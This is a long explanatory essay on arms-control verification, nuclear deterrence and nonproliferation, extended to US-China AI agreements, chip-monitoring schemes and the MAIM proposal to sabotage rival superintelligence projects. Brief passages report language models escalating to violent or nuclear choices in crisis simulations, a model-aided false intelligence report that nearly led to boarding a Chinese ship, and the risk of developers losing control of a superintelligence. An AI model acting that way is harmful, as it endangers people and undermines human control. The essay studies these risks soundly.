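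If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, B could accept any amount of monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and could respond at least as well as if it had never signed. The obstacle to a deal is therefore that inspections can also reveal other secrets kept near the weapon.

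Between the world wars, the powers that limited battleships could not limit armies or air forces, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Only inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. But Britain would not let inspectors in, partly because they would have discovered how few munitions it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of this shortage, it would have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

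Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding something. Iraq was hiding information about Saddam Hussein's security rather than weapons. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it was helping his opponents plot against him. The United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that inspections would have prevented the war if they had not also threatened Saddam's security. That is too confident, because by their own account the United States was trying to overthrow him throughout the period, and a government that wants to remove a regime may not be satisfied by proof that the regime has disarmed.

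In the 1980s American and Soviet negotiators wanted to abolish land-based intermediate-range missiles, which satellites could not track reliably because the launchers moved. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The two sides settled for more limited inspections, in which American inspectors would watch a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in 1987.

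Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. But they chose a few large cases, and the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, because some of the governments may have wanted the weapons anyway.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. Integration is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look reveals many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

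| | Few uses | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal | Warships, tanks, artillery. Deals rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Plants that make nuclear fuel. Deals need close inspection, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites, modern biotechnology. The "dead zone" |

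Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 kinds of weapon technology this way, some of them in more than one period because the technology changed. Five fell into the dead zone, where they expect agreements to fail. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks on a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side wanted to include the American space shuttle, and the Americans could find no acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would expose too much. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987.

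How hard a technology is to limit can also change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they agreed to cap them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed as well. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, but by 1970 only the missiles were in underground silos. Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence does not clearly favour either. If Vaynman and Volpe are even partly right, governments can make a weapon easier to limit by the way they build and deploy it.

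### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in the dead zone. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. Compliance is hard to verify because a laboratory may keep the same organism for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the difference is largely one of intent. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto.

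Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it. They learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued and that the military had caused the outbreak.

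Yeltsin's government then agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits to suspect sites. The visits broke down within a few years over access to Russian military laboratories and Russian demands to see Western companies' plants. The convention's full membership spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a system of declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its biological defence work and its companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum inspection needed to detect cheating was more than the maximum a state could safely accept.

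Vaynman and Volpe count the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention in favour of their theory because it was so badly flawed. But the theory predicts no agreement, so the convention should count somewhat against it. A better explanation is that a government will sign an unverifiable ban if it has little to lose. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and, as Trager argued, strong states thought them less effective than their other weapons. The Americans therefore gave up almost nothing by signing. The theory does explain why the Soviet leaders could break the ban for seventeen years without anyone proving it.

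### Counting warheads

The superpowers had much more success limiting nuclear missiles. In the 1972 SALT I agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads a missile carries. To limit warheads as well, the two sides had to let inspectors in, which they did under the 1991 START treaty and again under New START.

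New START took effect in 2011. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their forces, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose with the warheads already covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning anything about their design.

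Inspectors who check one missile at a time can still have a good chance of catching a cheat if they choose the missiles at random. If a country put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰), rising to 88 per cent over two years. A single discovery could end the treaty, so the country would risk a lot for a modest gain. In the model's terms, the gain was small because each side already had more than a thousand warheads. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be much harder to verify, because a few dozen hidden warheads would then decide which side dominated.

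Inspections under New START stopped before its limits did. Both sides suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023 suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits. By then the two countries had already abandoned the INF Treaty and other agreements, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The INF case shows that detecting a violation only helps if the other side has something to lose by being caught. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

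### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in decades. President Putin had offered to observe the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same, but the United States declined. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes six months without limits or talks. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for the first six months. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports that in July Russia's envoy in Geneva complained that the Americans were ready to load warheads from storage onto existing missiles, but conceded that they were not yet talking about an increase. Without inspections, neither government can easily tell whether the other has begun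 adding warheads. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000. A ratio based on existing arsenals would give China about an eighth of the American figure. China might find this hard to accept, since Japan came to find even three-fifths intolerable under the naval treaties. Equal ceilings would either let China multiply its arsenal or require the others to make very deep cuts. Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will cut 2,000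 American weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable for the dialogue. In one small change, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

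### The United States and China on AI

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI", as Trump wished. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

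An incident channel needs no verification, because each side benefits from being able to explain that an alarming event was an accident, and neither gives up any capability. Its weakness is that its terms are vague. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

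The November understanding went further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the agreement Xi and President Biden made two years earlier, which was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much broader, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break a promise that covers any military decision, but perhaps not one limited to major operations.

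Neither government can check that the other is keeping this promise. Whether a person approves an attack depends on software settings and procedures inside a command post. A missile launched by a machine looks the same on radar as one launched by an officer, and an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds may count as "involved". Either government could also change the software overnight. To verify the promise, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors examine their command systems, which both would be extremely reluctant to do.

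Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. They suggest that states regulate conduct instead of capabilities, so that observers need only watch for harmful effects. States would have to accept learning of a violation only after the damage. The November understanding does concern conduct, but observers may be unable to establish, even afterwards, who made the decision in question.

### Proposals for checking AI development

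Limits on the development of AI may be easier to verify than limits on its military use, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The data centres that house these chips are large, give off heat and draw as much power as a town. Satellites can find them, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one serving a video app. Most proposals therefore try to establish what the chips are doing without revealing the model.

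In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one such scheme. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but that its owner can later match to it. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to repeat parts of the training to show that the fingerprints came from a permitted run. If a country had a million chips and used one in a hundred for a forbidden run, inspectors who sampled 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used for that run.

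Other researchers have suggested a way to check where chips are. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. This would help to expose smuggling while disclosing very little else. There are also proposals for sealed computers, similar to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, that would test a model and report only whether it had broken a rule. They would be built from parts that both sides had examined.

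All of these schemes depend on knowing where the chips are. Sampling fails if a country has a secret stock, and millions of chips without monitoring features are already in use. China is also developing its own chips, and Bessent said that it had ordered few of the American chips it could still buy. Recording devices in American chips would therefore cover less and less of China's computing. Officials in each country would also suspect the other's devices of spying. As training methods improve, a given model requires fewer chips, so the parties would have to keep lowering any threshold. Finally, checks on training would not show how an army uses a model.

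Coe and Vaynman mention a cruder solution in a note on the interwar period. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to distinguish military lorries from civilian ones. The equivalent for AI would be a ceiling on all large data centres, which satellites could do much to verify. Both countries would have to give up many civilian uses of AI. When Bessent announced the November understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories must keep their lead.

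## Mutual deterrence

Rivals who cannot agree to limit a weapon may still be able to deter each other from using it. Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it not worth taking. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Under denial, the other side expects its action to fail, as when a country arms a neighbour against invasion. Under punishment, it expects to end up worse off even if the action succeeds. Nuclear deterrence works almost entirely by punishment, because nobody has a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

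Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think it was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Each could expect that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike. That expectation rests on four conditions:

1. Enough of the victim's weapons survive the attack to do terrible damage in return.
2. The victim knows who attacked.
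3. The attacker believes that the victim would really retaliate.
4. Leaders control their forces, so that weapons go off when they give the order and never otherwise.

### Secure and vulnerable arsenals

Suppose A and B from the earlier example both have the missile. The table gives A's payoff in points, first when both arsenals could survive an attack and then when neither could.

| | Secure arsenals | Vulnerable arsenals |
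|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks first | −100 | +10 |
| B attacks first | −100 | −100 |

If the arsenals are secure, A loses its cities whoever starts the war, so it gains nothing by attacking, even if it suspects that B is about to attack. If the arsenals are vulnerable, A gains 10 points by attacking and avoids the risk of losing 100.

A might attack even if it did not want the 10 points. Suppose its leaders find massacre repugnant and score a successful attack at −10. Let q be the chance that B will attack if A waits. Waiting is worth −100q, so attacking is better once q is above 10 per cent. B can make the same calculation, and each side's knowledge that the other is making it raises q. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

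Real arsenals lie somewhere between the two columns. Let π be the chance that A's attack destroys all of B's missiles, V the prize if it does, D the damage from B's retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attack itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the smallest prize that would make an attack worthwhile:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

As π falls towards zero, V* grows without limit. With the table's figures (a prize of 10 and damage of 100, ignoring I), A would have to be more than 91 per cent sure of destroying everything. If the damage were 1,000, A would have to be 99 per cent sure.

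It is hard for a country to be sure that a first strike would destroy all of a rival's missiles. If country B has 100 missiles and country A has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that A destroys them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. B can therefore deter A with a much smaller arsenal than A's, especially if it keeps some missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find. This calculation assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others'. If A could cut the links between B's leaders and all their missiles at once, having many missiles would not help B.

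Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the United States was well ahead in the 1940s and 1950s, and that mutually assured destruction took hold only in the 1960s, after much of that lead had gone. Both superpowers then nearly undermined it by continuing to look for an advantage, putting several warheads on each missile and working on better defences. The resulting instability led them to arms control.

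Missiles with multiple warheads and missile defences both threatened each side's ability to launch a second strike. One missile with ten warheads can destroy several missiles in their silos, so the side that fires first can destroy more missiles than it uses. A defensive system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, even though each feared an attack by the other.

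### Threats, blame and control

The other three conditions depend more on what people know and believe than on weapons. Radar can usually trace a missile to the country that fired it, but it cannot trace a bomb that arrives in a lorry, and it may not identify the owner of a submarine. With only two nuclear powers the suspect is obvious, but each additional power makes the attacker harder to identify.

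A threat to retaliate must also be credible. Once A has destroyed B's cities, B saves nobody by destroying A's, so A might hope that B's surviving officers would hold back. Britain deals with this by having each new prime minister write a sealed letter to the commanders of its missile submarines, with orders to follow if the government no longer exists. Nobody else knows these orders, so an attacker cannot count on restraint. A promise to retaliate on behalf of another country is even harder to make credible. President de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb. C has the same reason to doubt B's promise to protect it.

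The need for control can conflict with the need to survive. An attack might kill the leaders or cut them off, so a government may want its commanders to be able to fire without new orders. But those commanders could also fire if they mistakenly believed an attack had happened.

### More caution or more accidents

In 1981 Waltz extended the case for deterrence to other countries in an essay subtitled "More May Be Better". He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win with bearable losses, and that they often miscalculate. In his view, nuclear weapons make the calculation easy, since even a few warheads that survived an attack would cause unbearable losses. A new nuclear state could therefore deter a much stronger one, and its leaders would have strong reason to be careful, because a weak country would not survive a mistake. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly,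 so that each region could get used to them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that organisations handle the weapons, and that their routines and blind spots often lead them to do things no leader would choose. Officers hide mistakes to protect their careers and may favour war more than civilians do. Safety devices can themselves cause accidents. In one of Sagan's examples, from October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

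Waltz and Sagan were partly answering different questions. Waltz asked what a government would choose to do with nuclear weapons, while Sagan asked how much a government's choices determine what happens to those weapons. More nuclear states could mean fewer deliberate wars but more accidents, in which case whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

India and Pakistan provide some evidence for both Waltz's and Sagan's views. They tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil. More than a thousand people died in the fighting that followed. A follower of Waltz can point out that the war stayed small and that India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Sagan answered that the war still happened, and that Pakistani generals had planned it with little scrutiny from civilians. They may have thought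 that nuclear weapons made it safe to seize some territory.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain. Pakistan did not fire back. Sagan had predicted this kind of accident and Waltz this kind of restraint, though Pakistan might have reacted differently if the missile had killed people or arrived during a crisis.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons. By the arithmetic used earlier for the missile, deliberate use is less likely with nine independent holders than with one only if fear of retaliation makes each of them less than about a ninth as likely to fire as a sole holder would be. Waltz's argument makes such a reduction plausible, but it gives no reason to expect accidents to fall nearly as much.

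### Three false alarms

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic near Cuba and dropped practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the crew apparently never got the message. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for days, its batteries were nearly flat, and men were fainting from the heat.

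Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, later said that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to get the torpedo ready. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him down. Other veterans doubted this version. In Arkhipov's own account, the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and Savitsky thought it was under attack. In both versions the fourth condition failed, because a few exhausted men could have used a nuclear weapon that neither government had decided to use.

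Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the warning system, which had only recently entered service. The satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

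How close that came to war is debatable. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors might have waited a few minutes for ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. But tensions were high that autumn, and they might not have waited.

False alarms can also come from intelligence reports. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and an analyst had produced it with the help of a language model. American forces began planning to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The story rests on four anonymous sources (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits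 Times, 2026).

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems overstated, because boarding a merchant ship is several steps away from a nuclear exchange, and either government could have stopped at any of them. The B-59 incident came much closer to one. But the report reached American commanders when they were already at war and had little time to check it, which is when a false report does the most harm.

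Armies now want AI to help commanders decide faster, and the American plan for this includes nuclear command systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, sometimes without much warning. Those models are now out of date, but tests of 12 newer ones in 2025 gave similar results. Simulations also leave out the fear of dying, and that fear may have helped Arkhipov's argument.

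### A small risk every year

Let p be the chance of a nuclear war in any one year. The chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. If p never changes and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the chance of at least one war is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

| Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years | Chance of 77 years without a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 93% |
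| 1% | 39% | 46% |
| 4% | 87% | 4% |

If deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing within 50 years. With any constant annual risk, war eventually becomes almost certain. The total risk stays limited only if the annual risk keeps falling. If the annual risk started at 1 per cent and halved every decade, for example, the total chance of war would never exceed about 18 per cent.

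Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten, and the last column of the table shows why history does little to narrow the estimate. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. That record is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with a risk of 1 per cent. It would be unlikely with a risk of 4 per cent, but not impossible.

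Near misses provide limited evidence about how likely war was. Suppose there have been ten serious ones. If each had a one in ten chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was about 65 per cent, and the world was lucky to avoid it. If each had a one in a thousand chance, the overall chance was only about 1 per cent. Nobody can tell from the incidents alone which figure is right. The Petrov incident can be read as a disaster that one man prevented, or as a case in which the first of several safeguards worked. Governments also keep many such incidents secret.

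Finally, p is not constant. It changes with the number of nuclear states, their weapons and their quarrels, and it was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. Even if someone could calculate an average for the Cold War, it would describe a world with two large arsenals.

### Three large arsenals

China's growing arsenal is ending the two-power nuclear balance between the United States and Russia. China has about 600 warheads, far fewer than either country, but the Russian and American totals include thousands in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Each has roughly 1,700 deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Fujimoto and Benz note that in its 2022 nuclear review, the United States expected to face two major nuclear rivals by 2030 for the first time.

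A third nuclear arsenal need not change much for planners who want their weapons only to punish an attacker. Suppose the United States has 1,550 deployed warheads, an attack destroys 70 per cent of them, and 200 would be enough to devastate either rival. The remaining 465 would be enough to retaliate against both.

Planners need more warheads if they also want to be able to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch, as American planners long have. China has built about 320 new missile silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640 of the 1,550, leaving about 900 for Russia. American officials would then have a case for adding 640. But Russia could not tell that the new warheads were meant for China, so it would have a case for adding some of its own. China built its silos partly because it feared that the United States could destroy its older and much smaller force.

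Equal arsenals do not solve the problem either. With 1,550 warheads each, any one of the three would face 3,100 if the other two joined forces. Nor can each of the three have as many as the other two combined. If A has at least as many as B and C combined, and B has at least as many as A and C combined, then C must have none. Two rivals can settle for parity, but three can do so only if each is sure that the other two won't join forces.

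A third arsenal might also discourage attacks. If the United States and Russia fired most of their warheads at each other, China would dominate what was left, so both have an extra reason not to start. This benefit depends on each country knowing who is attacking it. During a crisis between two of the three, a missile from an unidentified submarine could lead the target to retaliate against the wrong country.

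### Deterring a race for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring states from acquiring a weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence is meant to stop them from using one they already have. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a play on MAD, mutually assured destruction.

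Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust it to refrain, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could do this because such projects need huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. If every state expects sabotage, none will try to gain sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this will happen anyway, and want to make it orderly. States would begin with spying and covert interference, and move to open attacks on data centres or wider hostilities only if milder steps failed. They would also build data centres away from cities and accept inspections.

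MAIM fits the first condition least well, because it does not rely on retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe it as pre-emption, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and treat the parallel with MAD as mainly a teaching aid. In MIRI's terms, the scheme relies on denial, so the reliability of sabotage matters a great deal.

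Suppose a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 points and would lose 5 by trying and failing. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − s) − 5s, which is negative only if s is above about 95 per cent. MIRI doubts that sabotage could succeed nearly that often. Developers keep copies of their work and can rebuild, and in the war games its essay describes, each side's sabotage slowed the other down without halting it. A threat of punishment would lower the threshold. If the rival would also inflict 50 points of damage elsewhere whether or not the sabotage worked, s would need to be above only about 48 per cent, but a state that threatened that much damage would be threatening something close to war.

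Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, since threats would still steer states away from the riskiest methods and force them to spend effort on protection. Delay also weakens the incentive to race, because a state that is six months ahead gains little from racing if its rival can set it back six months.

MAIM also reverses the usual relation between security and stability. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when missiles can survive an attack, because their owner can safely wait. But a data centre that could survive an attack would end MAIM, because its owner could then race without fear. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI projects to remain exposed. However, any government can leave the arrangement by moving its computers underground or spreading the work over many sites, and it already has good reasons to protect them against thieves and ordinary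 hackers.

On the second condition, Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it may be impossible to tell who carried out an attack by advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer who fears sabotage is deterred whoever the saboteur may be. They are right about the developer, but the victim may still want revenge. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project, the United States might blame China.

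Knowing whether there is anything to sabotage is a harder problem for the would-be saboteur. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing than they expected. If one large AI project in 100 is a real bid for dominance, and spies detect 90 per cent of real bids but also raise the alarm over 5 per cent of harmless projects, about 85 per cent of alarms will be false. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that bad information could lead to attacks, but say that this danger comes from the race itself and that inspections under MAIM would reduce it. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would already need to detect violations to make the threat that is supposed to win it inspections.

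The two sides disagree most about the third condition, credibility. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a developer can advance in steps that are each too small to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney add that a government might not dare to attack. In its 2018 nuclear review, the United States left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative still, so nuclear deterrence also protects the AI project from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the limit at AI research that runs without people. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, and they note that vague threats often work. Nobody has published the exact size of cyberattack that would bring an American military response, yet the American power grid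 has never been taken down by one.

This argument for vague threats is more convincing when the aim is to deter a sudden, destructive act than when it is to deter gradual progress. Each month of faster AI research looks much like the month before, and the companies doing it also make products that millions of people use.

The companies also make the fourth condition hard to meet. Governments built and owned nuclear weapons from the start, but private firms lead in AI. MIRI suggests that governments may let these firms press ahead for fear that intervening would lose the race. The developers of a superintelligence might also lose control of it, whereas a missile stays in its silo until someone launches it. Hendrycks and Khoja count this risk in favour of MAIM, since even an ally would have reason to stop a project that its makers could not control. The risk gives rivals a stronger motive for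 sabotage, but it does not help them judge when to carry it out.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each of the three premises it depends on is more likely than not.

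American strategists have also considered the reverse case, in which China leads. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) about AGI, or AI that matches people at most tasks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his suggestion that cyberattacks on the leading country's systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If so, the threat of sabotage is more believable but less frightening to that country.

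Researchers at the American think tank RAND have looked for ways to make coming second in the race to advanced AI less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry and also emphasise resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's early use of AGI would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres, much as a country with missile submarines has less reason to fire first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that no such resilience is possible, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. Delaney doubts that the winner would be so dominant, at least at first. He thinks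 that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead of a nuclear power, and that a few dozen surviving warheads might be enough to deter the superintelligence's owner.

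## Clubs that keep a technology from spreading

Rivals who threaten one another with a weapon usually still agree that nobody else should have it. They can form a club to deny it to other countries, mainly by refusing to sell the materials and machines for making it. The club's few members restrain one another loosely, through deterrence and an occasional treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union ran such a club for nuclear weapons from the late 1960s, while each had thousands of warheads for use against the other.

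Refusing to sell costs money, so every supplier is tempted to cheat. Suppose that A would earn s by selling C a guidance system for the missile, and would suffer harm d once C had the missile. Let p be the chance that every other supplier refuses C. If A sells, it ends up with s − d. If A refuses, it can expect to lose (1 − p)d, since C may find another seller. Refusing is the better choice only if

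p > s/d.

With five other suppliers, each 95 per cent likely to refuse, p is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A would then refuse a sale worth a fifth of the harm but make one worth four-fifths of it. A club is therefore easiest to hold together when few countries make the goods and the market for them is small.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its upper tier consists of the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The bargain has four parts:

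- The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- All other members promise not to acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.
- Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that have the technology should help the others.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

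A member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

IAEA inspectors audit the nuclear material that a state declares. They measure it, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. This is difficult at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing without exceeding the margin of error.

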